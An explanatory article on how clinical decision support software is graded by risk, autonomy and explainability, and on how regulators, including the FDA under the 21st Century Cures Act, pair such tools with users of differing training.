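# Matching user qualification to decision complexity in clinical decision support

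## What clinical decision support is and why its user matters

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that offers information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease in a patient. Some writers define it more broadly. In *Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, a white paper for a US government health research agency, Karsh (2009) included paper order forms and the menu on a prescribing screen, because a menu that offers only certain doses influences the prescriber's choice. Most of the argument about who should use CDS concerns the narrower kind, software that gives advice.

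A doctor, nurse or pharmacist usually reads that advice and decides what to do before it reaches the patient. Makers, hospitals and regulators count on that person to stop bad advice. Whether the person can do so depends on what the advice is about and what the person knows.

### Three tools

The drug-interaction alert is one of the simplest forms of CDS. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines and recorded conditions, and warns the doctor if it finds a known hazard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains what decision support the agency regulates, gives the similar example of a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can also narrow the airways. Such a warning contains one narrow claim that a pharmacist,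 a family doctor and an experienced ward nurse would all understand. A user can check it against a drug reference in a minute or two.

A ranked list of treatments is harder to check. The software takes facts from the patient's record, such as a diagnosis of glaucoma, and ranks the available treatments. The user still chooses, but the ranking is a recommendation. To disagree with it, the user has to know why the second option might be better than the first for this patient, and whether the list is missing an option it should include.

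Other software issues a diagnosis. One program in the FDA's examples analyses an image of a skin lesion, calculates its fractal dimension (a measure of how irregular a pattern is) and reports whether the lesion is malignant or benign. A dermatologist cannot repeat the calculation by eye, but she can examine the lesion and form her own opinion. This gives her a partial check on the result, which a user with no training in skin disease lacks.

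### Licences, users and devices

A licence is legal permission to practise a health profession. In the US, states issue licences based on education and examinations. A profession's scope of practice is the set of acts that its licence permits. For instance, a registered nurse may give a chemotherapy infusion that a physician has ordered but does not ordinarily choose the drug. Licences are less specific than training, however. A US physician's licence does not name a specialty, so it also permits a family doctor to prescribe chemotherapy, though few would.

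The FDA's guidance defines a health care professional (HCP) as anyone a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. The definition includes licensed practical nurses, speech-language pathologists, pharmacists and physicians. The term therefore covers people with roughly one year of professional training as well as people with more than ten.

The intended user is the kind of person the maker says the software is designed for. The FDA recommends that makers identify this user in the software or its labelling. The actual user may be someone else, such as a student or a doctor covering for a colleague in another specialty.

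US law treats software as a medical device, subject to FDA oversight, when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate disease. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from that category. The FDA guidance explains the four criteria for exclusion. One is that the software must enable a health care professional (HCP) to carry out independent review, which means assessing the basis for a recommendation themselves so that the decision does not rest primarily on the software.

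### Automation bias

The main threat to independent review is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Researchers first studied it mostly in aviation and industrial process control. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

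One kind of error in using clinical decision support is an error of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

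In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues tested for this error in a simulated prescribing system. Medical students near the end of their degree worked through lists of drugs, each containing one that was plainly dangerous for the patient described. When the system raised no alert for that drug, the students missed it more often than when they had no decision support. They had access to a drug reference and had been told to double-check.

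Lyell and colleagues point to earlier human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information needed to refute it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". According to the FDA, urgency makes the problem worse because the user has no time to consider anything else.

Users can also err by rejecting too much advice. Karsh cites studies in which clinicians overrode drug safety alerts more than 90% of the time. Many of those overrides may have been justified, but a user who dismisses nearly every alert is no better at telling useful alerts from useless ones than a user who obeys almost all of them.

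### A ranking of chemotherapy drugs

An example from the FDA's guidance shows how much the reader matters. A program takes a patient's cancer diagnosis and demographics from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and ranks the FDA-approved chemotherapy drugs for that cancer based on the reported outcomes.

The program also shows the reader how it selected the studies, the full report of each one, and a short summary of each study's strength. The summary covers the number of patients, the outcomes measured, whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, and what they compared the drug with. The program highlights the studies that most closely match the patient and lists the warnings and contraindications from each drug's approved labelling. The decision is not urgent, so the reader has time to review all this.

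Suppose the first drug on the list is cisplatin, which can damage the kidneys, and this patient's kidneys already work poorly. The ranking uses only the patient's diagnosis and demographics, so the order would be the same for someone with healthy kidneys. The warning is available to read, but somebody has to connect it with the patient's blood tests, decide how much it matters, and know what to give instead.

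An oncologist would recognise the usual treatments for the cancer and notice if one were missing or ranked oddly low. She would still need to know which outcome the ranking is based on, because a drug that shrinks tumours in more patients does not always lengthen their lives. She would also need to know whether the trials enrolled people as old or as frail as her patient. Her expertise also varies by cancer, so if she mostly treats breast cancer, she may be unsure about a rare sarcoma.

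A primary care physician can read a trial report, and may know the patient's kidneys, heart and home life better than the oncologist does, but is less likely to know enough about oncology to spot a questionable ranking. That requires knowing which drugs oncologists combine, which they hold back until a first treatment has failed, and whether the comparison treatment in an older trial is still used.

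A nurse who gives these drugs every day knows how they affect patients, and might foresee sooner than either doctor that this patient will not complete a full course of the first drug on the list. But to judge the order of the list, the nurse would need to weigh one trial's design and results against another's, a skill that giving the drugs does not teach. A nurse from a general ward would need to learn about the drugs as well.

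The patient knows things that aren't in any of the studies, such as whether numb fingers would end her working life or how much sickness she would accept for a few more months. She would need to learn almost everything else from the beginning, including what a comparison group is for and why an average result in several hundred people may not apply to her. She would also need facts from her own record and an understanding of which ones matter to the choice.

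### The reviewer's dilemma

All four readers have the same ranking and the same studies. They differ largely in their unaided competence, which is the ability, from training or experience, to make the decision without the software. Human review protects the patient only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Unaided competence is the most obvious source of that ability, but it also makes the advice less necessary.

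In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the software makes the right recommendation in 90. A user who would have decided 60 correctly alone, and who accepts every recommendation, now gets 90 right. The user's review contributes nothing to that gain, and ten patients receive the wrong treatment with a professional's approval. A user who would have decided 95 correctly alone drops to 90 by doing the same. To do better than the software, a user must reject some of the ten bad recommendations without rejecting many of the good ones. A more competent user is more likely to manage this, so the people with the most to gain from advice may be the least able to judge it.

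Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. A doctor who could not have chosen a drug can still look up whether the suggested dose is within the normal range. The value of the advice also depends on what would have happened without it. A primary care physician with an oncologist down the corridor can refer the patient instead of relying on the ranking. In a remote clinic there may be no specialist to refer to, so the same imperfect ranking could be much more useful.

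### From fixed rules to open questions

The older forms of CDS mostly applied rules written in advance. *Access Medicine*, a guide on the US government's health IT website, begins with checks for excessive doses, drug interactions and allergies. Slightly more advanced systems calculate values from the patient's data, such as creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function. More sophisticated ones watch for trends, such as a steady fall in the proportion of red cells in the blood, which a clinician might miss while each value still looks acceptable. A user who doubts such a rule can, at least in principle, find and read it.

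Rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and clinicians have many other questions. Karsh reported an estimate that physicians had about eight unanswered questions for every ten outpatient visits. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language, can attempt to answer nearly any such question.

Mayo Clinic Platform, the technology arm of the US hospital group, launched a commercial product of this kind in November 2026. *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* (Pennic, 2026) describes a chat tool inside the electronic health record. Clinicians type questions about complex patients in natural language, and the replies cite peer-reviewed literature. The company updates the tool daily and includes 22 clinical calculators. The tool helps with both diagnosis and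 care decisions, according to *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026). A single chat window can therefore serve as a reference book, a ranked list or a diagnostic program, depending on the question. The platform's chief medical officer said that it "does not replace clinical judgment", so the user still has to check its answers.

Clinicians often ask about fields other than their own. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of 952,008 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence, a rival language-model service. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that these clinicians had sent about 271 million questions in two and a half years, and that between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The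 highest figure is for emergency medicine, whose doctors see every kind of complaint, so a question that counts as cardiology may still be part of their daily work, but even the lowest figure is about a third. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, concludes that a consultation helps most at the edge of the clinician's competence, where a wrong answer is also hardest to recognise.

The study describes use but does not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena, a Harvard health economist and physician, counted questions beyond clinicians' expertise among the study's two main findings. Access is likely to widen further, as Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration*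 that the company now offers to connect the service to any electronic health record without licence or integration fees.

Users still need to check answers that come with citations. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), a *JAMA* editorial on the study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the answer reflects the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found two such errors. OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage with a summary of research that did not apply. These two examples do not show how often the tool errs. A pharmacist who knows the usual dose would catch the first error, but to catch the second, a user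 would have to open the cited research and know enough about miscarriage to see that it concerned a different situation.

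## How tools and users are graded and paired

A person suited to check one answer may not be suited to check the next, so regulators and researchers have tried to match tools and users more systematically. They grade tools by the harm an error could do and by how much the software does without a person's approval, and they sort users by training. They agree much less on how to pair tools with users.

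### The IMDRF grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) grades software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The grade depends on what people do with the output and on how serious the patient's condition is.

Software "informs" care if its output will not trigger any action soon, such as a list of treatments for a disease. It "drives" care if its output guides the next test or treatment, for instance by flagging early signs of disease or helping a doctor make a diagnosis. It "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on the output immediately or soon, or if the software delivers therapy through a connected device.

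A condition is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. A serious condition progresses moderately and is often curable. A mistake could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or to lasting harm, but clinicians normally have time to think. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Combining the two scales gives four categories, with IV the highest.

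| Condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software that analyzes brain scans to distinguish strokes caused by clots from those caused by bleeding is in category IV, because the doctor must choose a treatment quickly and clot-dissolving drugs can make a bleed worse. A calculator for a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose is in category II, and a program that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I. A program that measures a skin lesion's fractal dimension and reports whether it is malignant is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in category III.

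The grid has no scale for the user. IMDRF lists many things that affect patient safety, including how well the user can detect an erroneous output, how transparent the software is and how complex its clinical model is, but it sets the category using only the two factors in the table. Two programs in the same category can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

IMDRF includes the type of user in its definitions of the conditions. It expects specialised, trained users in critical conditions, and either specialised or lay users in the others. However, if lay users rely on software in a serious condition without support from specialised professionals, IMDRF counts the condition as critical, which raises the software by one category in every column.

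IMDRF grades serious conditions lower partly because an unhurried user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. The exception exists because extra time is little help to someone who does not know what a right recommendation looks like. IMDRF describes the insulin calculator as helping patients but still puts it in category II, which fits the exception only if a professional supports the patient. If the patient used it alone, it would move to category III.

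Not every scheme raises the grade for lay use. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses four risk tiers and puts information for patients one tier below decision support for clinicians, on the grounds that errors in patient information do not directly drive clinical decisions. That is doubtful when a patient reads that his chest pain is probably indigestion and stays at home, because he has then made a clinical decision with no clinician there to question it.

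IMDRF said its categories were a common vocabulary, not a legal classification. The FDA still drew on the grid in its 2019 draft guidance, as *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* describes.

### Autonomy and explainability

Autonomy is the degree to which software output affects care without a person approving it. The 2014 grid hardly separates it from risk, since the "treats or diagnoses" column contains both a scan reading that a doctor considers and a therapy that a machine delivers. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the grid, describes autonomy separately and gives it four levels:

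- With non-autonomous software, the user considers the output and then decides.
- With supervised software, the output takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop it.
- Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only for certain results or circumstances.
- With autonomous software, the output affects the next step in care without any user intervening.

Conditional autonomy can look like full human review. In one IMDRF example, a program searches health records for people with prediabetes. A clinician reviews every patient whose score exceeds a threshold but is not told about the rest, so she can correct false alarms but not missed cases, however expert she is. IMDRF judges the risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would need much stronger evidence in a cancer screening program. *The case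 for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia et al., 2025) sets out criteria for delegating cases to software and applies them to a tool for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope.

IMDRF also distinguishes three levels of explainability. At the highest level, the software shows its logic in a form the user can evaluate, such as a decision tree. At the middle level, it gives a partial explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. At the lowest level, it gives no explanation, or its logic is too complex for its intended audience. Explainability therefore depends partly on the user. A saliency map over a chest X-ray might help a radiologist see that a rib had influenced the result, but it would mean little to a patient.

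*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades autonomy from A0 to A4 by who authorises an action. A0 is informational support and A1 is advice. At A2, the software prepares an action, such as a prescription ready to send, and a person must give explicit, informed approval for that patient before its release. At A3, the software acts within fixed bounds and nobody approves the individual case at the time. A4 is adaptive autonomous management, which might mean adjusting a treatment over months as the patient responds.

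At A1, the doctor receives advice but still has to write the order, and may notice a strange dose while typing it. At A2, the order is already complete and the doctor approves it with one click, which may be more convenient but removes the chance to notice a mistake while typing. At A3, the order no longer needs approval, so nobody can stop that particular action beforehand.

Liu and Liu use the scale to grade each combination of task and action within a particular workflow. A single chat tool might be at A0 when it summarises a guideline, A1 when it recommends a drug and A2 when it drafts the prescription. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could reasonably keep a tool at A1 indefinitely. They also call for independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level.

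Utah officials posted draft language for a bill that makes similar distinctions on 24 November 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the bill's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or chooses treatment without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for that individual before it reaches the patient.

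### When risk, complexity and autonomy diverge

Risk, autonomy and complexity (how much information and judgement a decision takes) are hard to put on one scale, because they often don't increase together across different clinical tasks. More autonomy does tend to add risk if everything else stays the same. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* gives each level of autonomy a risk profile, starting with "minimal" where the clinician does everything and "very low" where software marks up an X-ray for the dentist.

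An alert that a patient has a severe penicillin allergy, for example, carries high risk because ignoring it could kill the patient. But the decision is simple, and the software only warns. A newly qualified nurse could understand the alert and check it with the patient.

Software that automatically orders a routine blood test acts without anyone's approval, but the worst result of an error is usually a wasted or delayed test. Radiation treatment planning is both dangerous and complex, and IMDRF puts software that helps with it in category III. Such software can still be entirely non-autonomous if a specialist examines each plan before treatment. IMDRF's examples also include a system that uses glucose monitor readings to set the background dose of insulin automatically. The calculation concerns one main quantity, but a large error could be fatal and may take effect before anyone sees it.

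A single grade hides differences that matter for choosing a user. An error in either the penicillin alert or the treatment plan could kill a patient, but only the plan needs a specialist to check it. The glucose system's software accuracy and dose limits matter more than the choice of user, because nobody approves each dose.

Some schemes therefore grade several properties together. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes one in which a hospital first divides its work into tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medicines. It assigns each task a tier according to clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, urgency, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. It then checks for reasons to require more review, such as irreversible harm or conflicting information, and finally decides who may act on the output and who must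 supervise. Drafting and summarising fall in a low-risk, easily verified tier, while high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify stay with physicians. Because verifiability is graded separately, such a scheme can treat the penicillin alert and a chemotherapy ranking differently, though both concern dangerous drugs.

### Four kinds of user

IMDRF's 2025 text sorts intended users into four groups. Lay users include patients, family caregivers and community health volunteers. Licensed professionals who are not physicians include registered nurses, dentists, psychologists and physiotherapists. General practitioners include family doctors and, in IMDRF's table, nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. The last group is specialist physicians, such as radiologists and oncologists.

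The groups are useful for describing a product, but they do not rank people by competence in a particular decision. A dentist is in the same group as a physiotherapist but knows far more about tooth decay than an oncologist does. A dermatologist counts as a specialist even when reading an ECG, so the label "specialist" is useful only if it names the specialty.

IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts of use. The context includes the user, the setting, when the output arrives in the patient's care, and what it contributes to the decision. Suppose a company sells its skin-lesion program to dermatologists and then offers the same code to the public as a phone app. A false "benign" result may do little harm in the clinic, because the dermatologist also examines the lesion, but a phone user who gets the same result may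 cancel her appointment with a dermatologist. Accuracy measured in the clinic is therefore not enough to judge whether the app is safe.

IMDRF suggests that makers consider whether the software lets new kinds of users perform a task, whether users need expertise or access to it, and whether they have time to review the basis for the output.

Adding a professional does not always make a product safer. IMDRF compares two versions of a program that shows trends from a wearable monitor to people with heart failure. Only the patient sees the data in the first version, while in the second a clinician also sees it, can interpret it, and does not depend on the patient to recognise when to call. But the second version creates new hazards, because it has to present the same information adequately to two very different readers, and each might assume that the other is watching.

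### A ladder of roles

The simplest rule for pairing tools with users is to give harder decisions to people in more highly trained roles. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2013) arrived at a version of this rule in *Beyond the threshold* while considering why doctors ignore so many computer alerts. They suggested that this happens partly because alerts often go to the wrong person. Doctors train to process complex information and make judgements under uncertainty, and may be inefficient at simple tasks that a less skilled colleague or a computer could do. Jones and colleagues proposed ordering decision support by how specific the guideline is, how complex the data are, how risky the options are and how much the patient's preferences matter.

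The table starts with routine testing of HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. This needs only laboratory results, carries very low risk and involves no patient preference, so the table lists automation as the decision-maker. Managing high blood pressure is moderately complex because it requires blood pressure readings and knowing what the patient wants and whether he takes his medicines. The risk is low, the patient's preferences help rank the options, and the decision-maker is a nurse. Depression counts as complex because the decision depends on the patient's symptoms, how long they have lasted, his work, and his feelings about side effects and about taking medicine at all. The risk is low, and the decision-maker is a physician assistant, a clinician with shorter training than a physician who can diagnose and treat.

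Three examples are very complex. Chronic low back pain combined with depression involves psychological and social factors and carries moderate to high risk. Prostate cancer carries high risk, and the decision draws on pathology, laboratory tests, symptoms and the patient's priorities. Both go to a physician. Managing a ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient, also carries high risk and requires blood gas measurements, imaging and heart monitoring. For this task, *Beyond the threshold* has a physician decide on the protocol and a respiratory therapist or registered nurse make the changes to treatment.

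The same paper describes a ventilator system that shows how the division can work. If a patient's arterial oxygen pressure falls below 60 mmHg, the system suggests raising the oxygen supply and repeating the blood test 15 minutes later. A nurse can do this without being able to design the protocol, because the physician's judgement is already built into it and the repeat test quickly shows whether the change helped. The nurse still has to recognise when the protocol does not fit a patient, such as when oxygen is falling because a tube has slipped.

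An older study, *Is increasing complexity of algorithms the price for higher accuracy?*, gives some support to matching user qualification to decision complexity. It compared algorithms for managing chronic cough in people with HIV in a low-income country. It concluded that inexperienced staff with brief training could use validated flowcharts for simple problems in basic care, but that in referral hospitals, a flowchart accurate enough to approach a specialist's competence would be almost impossible to apply. Software removes part of that obstacle because a computer can follow a hundred branches as easily as five, but the user must still collect the right findings and judge whether the result makes sense.

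The ladder is based on the assumptions that a diagnosis shows how hard a decision will be and that people in higher roles are more skilled at making it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a stable patient with mildly raised blood pressure. A nurse with a good protocol can adjust the treatment, and sending every such patient to a physician would waste time. But if a patient's blood pressure stays high on three drugs and his kidneys are failing, the diagnosis still assigns him to a nurse, even though many physicians would want a specialist's help.

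The top level, "physician", is also too broad. It includes both oncologists and primary care physicians, but only the oncologist is likely to notice a treatment missing from a ranked list of chemotherapy drugs. At lower levels, the order of roles can be wrong. For example, a nurse who has adjusted insulin doses for twenty years is probably a better judge of an insulin recommendation than a surgeon.

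### Unaided competence

A second approach is to look beyond a person's role and assess whether they could make the decision without the software. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group led by the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, made this ability a condition in its 2017 voluntary guidelines. Miliard's *Coalition publishes CDS software design guidelines for a post-21st Century Cures Act* lists software developers, clinical societies, patient advocates, care providers and insurers among the coalition's members.

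The guidelines concern "medium-risk" software. In *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software*, Comstock explains that this category falls between tools unlikely to injure anyone and tools that could seriously hurt someone and give the user no reasonable chance to review the basis for a recommendation. The Coalition left the most dangerous tools to the FDA.

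*CDS Coalition lays out 3 standards for clinical decision support developers* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the intended user's competence may come from training or experience. The Coalition's other two conditions are that the software must be transparent, so that the user can see the clinical logic and patient data behind a recommendation, and that the user must have enough time to reflect on the recommendation.

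Thompson (2017) argues in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software* that governments require advance approval only when a product could do grave harm and its users cannot protect themselves with ordinary care. Power tools cause about 125,000 injuries a year in the US but are sold without such approval because buyers can see the danger. Patients cannot judge a new drug this way, since the evidence may fill thousands of pages. Thompson groups medium-risk decision support with power tools, provided that a skilled user can see the software's logic and has time to think. Such a user can assess the result and check any recommendation that looks suspicious.

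The three conditions depend on one another. A user can't find a recommendation suspicious without some idea of what the right one would be, and no amount of time or transparency will give a complete novice that idea. An expert has little chance to apply her expertise if she has ten seconds to decide or can't see the data the software used.

The Coalition's members also had a stake in the argument. Thompson's *Coalition Finalizes Guidelines for the Design of Medium Risk Clinical Decision Support* expresses the hope that good self-regulation will make the FDA less likely to extend its control. The agency's 2022 guidance counted software for time-critical decisions (those too urgent for the user to review the advice) as a regulated device. BioWorld reported that Thompson objected that the law contained no such test. His own guidelines had asked that users have time to reflect, but as a voluntary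 design standard.

Judging users by whether they could make the decision unaided works better for the chemotherapy ranking than the ladder does. This test accepts an oncologist who treats the cancer in question and excludes a primary care physician who could not choose among the drugs alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Industry coalition finalizes clinical decision support guidelines aimed at self-regulation* gives both primary care physicians and specialists as examples of competent users, so the same physician could qualify for a tool about blood pressure but not for one about chemotherapy.

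The rule assumes that anyone who can make a decision can also check a computer's answer to it. But some people may be able to check an answer they could not have worked out themselves, so the rule can be too strict. For example, a woman with diabetes who cannot calculate her mealtime insulin lacks unaided competence, but if she knows that she normally takes about six units, she would question a recommendation of sixty. She can catch the most dangerous kind of error, though probably not a recommendation of eight units when five was right.

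It can also be too lenient. A dermatologist is competent to diagnose a skin lesion, but if software detects a pattern too fine for the eye and its result differs from her diagnosis, she cannot easily tell which is wrong.

The more serious complaint is that requiring unaided competence excludes the people who most need help. If the software is right in 90 cases out of 100 and users must get at least 80 right alone, the rule excludes a user who gets 60 right and has the most to gain.

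The Coalition would let such users have software, but with more responsibility on its maker to validate it. Health Data Management's *Industry group issues its clinical decision support guidelines* reports Thompson's view that makers of medium-risk software should either leave decisions to qualified users or validate the product properly. If the user cannot decide alone, the software is in effect making the decision, and the guidelines then place a "heightened responsibility for validation" on its maker. In the example, the ten wrong recommendations would reach patients with no effective check, so someone should establish beforehand that there are no more than ten and that none is disastrous.

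This justifies demanding more evidence, but it is a weak reason to refuse the tool once that evidence exists. A maker can avoid the cost of the extra testing by naming specialists as the intended users, even if many buyers will be generalists. The rule also compares the user with the decision without considering the available alternatives. In a clinic with no specialist, denying the tool to a user who gets 60 decisions right without it means that patients receive 60 correct decisions instead of 90.

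### Measured performance

Under the remaining rule, a kind of user may have the tool if tests show that such users decide well enough with it, regardless of their titles or unaided ability. The same reasoning underlies validating a product for a named kind of user, and it appears in proposals for more autonomous systems. In October 2026 the American Medical Association, the main US physicians' organisation, issued a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks. Its central principle, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*, is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Liu and Liu similarly propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that links what a system may do to evidence from the place where it will operate and to the remaining risks.

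The insulin calculator suits this rule because a trial can give it to ordinary patients and record how often they choose a safe dose with and without it. If they do much better with it and dangerous doses are rare, it hardly matters that many of them could not have done the calculation themselves.

What counts as "well enough" can depend on the standard used, however. A nurse whose correct decisions rise from 60 to 90 with the software does much better than when working alone, but still falls short of a specialist who gets 95 right. It is fair to compare the nurse's results with and without the software if patients would otherwise see the same nurse working alone, and to compare them with the specialist's if patients could see the specialist.

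An overall score can also hide whether the user is checking anything. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases. One user accepts every recommendation and scores 90. Another corrects half of the wrong recommendations, never rejects a right one, and scores 95. Both would pass a test with a threshold of 85. If the software later becomes less accurate, perhaps because the hospital starts treating a different mix of patients, and is right in only 70 cases, the first user falls to 70 and the second to 85. A test of how well people catch errors has to include enough wrong recommendations and score them separately. Experiments on whether training helps have had to do this.

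Rare errors are harder to measure. If a tool makes a potentially fatal recommendation once in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 300 cases has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of containing none. The trial's results might therefore be excellent even though the most serious danger went undetected.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, offer a partial remedy for systems that take physical action, such as surgical robots and machines that move patients. They require demonstrated competence but also limit a system's authority according to how recoverable its failures are, meaning whether someone can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the harm has a limit. Their framework still needs empirical testing, but the idea also applies to tools that only give advice. A nurse who accepts too low a dose of a blood pressure drug will probably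 see the problem at the next reading, whereas a surgeon who removes a prostate on bad advice cannot restore it. Two tools with the same measured accuracy could therefore justify different requirements for the user.

Measured performance is hardest to rely on with general-purpose chat tools. A trial of nurses asking about blood pressure would give little reason to trust the same nurses' use of the tool for questions about a miscarriage, and no maker can run a trial for every subject a clinician might raise. A hospital could approve the tool only for tested tasks, in line with Liu and Liu's grading by task and action, but it would then need a reliable way to identify which task each question belongs to as it arrives.

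## Which combinations of tool and user allow independent review under US law

A maker can sell decision support software in the US without showing that users decide well with it, or that they could manage without it, if the software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the maker must design the software for health care professionals and let them independently review the basis of each recommendation. Congress set these terms in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

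### The four criteria

The exclusion is a single long sentence in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government's printing of the statute. The FDA divides that sentence into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
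2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about one patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

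Software that meets all four criteria is non-device CDS. Decision support that fails at least one is device CDS and remains subject to FDA regulation.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data that the software uses, so a user's training cannot make up for failing them. One program in the FDA's examples reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and suggests approved treatments, and it is a device even if only cancer specialists use it. A program into which a doctor types the result of an authorised test for one lung cancer mutation can qualify as non-device software, because the test has already turned the raw signal into a finding. Similarly, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

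Criterion 3 sets two conditions. First, the software's output must be a recommendation, which the FDA takes to mean information or options that a professional considers along with whatever else she knows about the patient. A list of treatments qualifies, ranked or unranked, but a program that names the diagnosis or directs a particular treatment does not. Second, the recommendation must go to a health care professional. Software that advises patients or their caregivers about disease is a device, however simple the advice and however well the maker explains it.

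Criterion 4 requires the software to enable "such health care professional" to review the basis for its advice. "Such" refers to the professional in criterion 3, so the person who receives the advice must be able to review its basis. A maker could not meet this criterion by explaining the basis only to a hospital's purchasing committee. The criterion also concerns the maker's intent rather than users' behavior, so software can meet it even if many users never open the evidence, as long as the maker designed it so that they could and did not mean them to rely mainly on the advice.

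Congress addressed the harm a wrong recommendation could cause in a separate paragraph of the statute, not in the four criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, can bring an excluded program back under regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. The factors the Secretary must consider include the likelihood and severity of harm, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation, and "the intended user and user environment". The statutory paragraph gives officials a clear reason to ask who will use the software, although its only example is whether the user will be a health care professional.

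### The 2019 matrix

In September 2019 the FDA published draft guidance that combined three factors: who the user is, whether the advice can be reviewed, and how serious the patient's condition is. The agency took the three levels of seriousness from the IMDRF grid but used only the column for software that informs care. It reasoned that software in the other two columns goes beyond making recommendations and so fails criterion 3.

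| Patient's condition | Can the user review the basis? | User is an HCP | User is a patient or caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Yes | Not a device | Oversight |
| Critical | No | Oversight | Oversight |
| Serious | Yes | Not a device | Oversight |
| Serious | No | Oversight | Oversight |
| Non-serious | Yes | Not a device | Enforcement discretion |
| Non-serious | No | Enforcement discretion | Oversight |

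"Oversight" meant that the FDA intended to enforce the rules for medical devices. "Enforcement discretion" meant that the rules legally applied but the agency did not intend to enforce them.

If the user was a professional who could review the basis for the software's recommendations, the software was not a device, however serious the patient's condition. The FDA's examples include a program that estimates how much intravenous fluid a burned patient needs. Severe burns can kill, but the program uses a published formula based on the area of the burns, and a nurse or doctor could repeat the calculation. Seriousness could make no difference because software that meets the four criteria is not a device, so the FDA's device rules do not apply to it.

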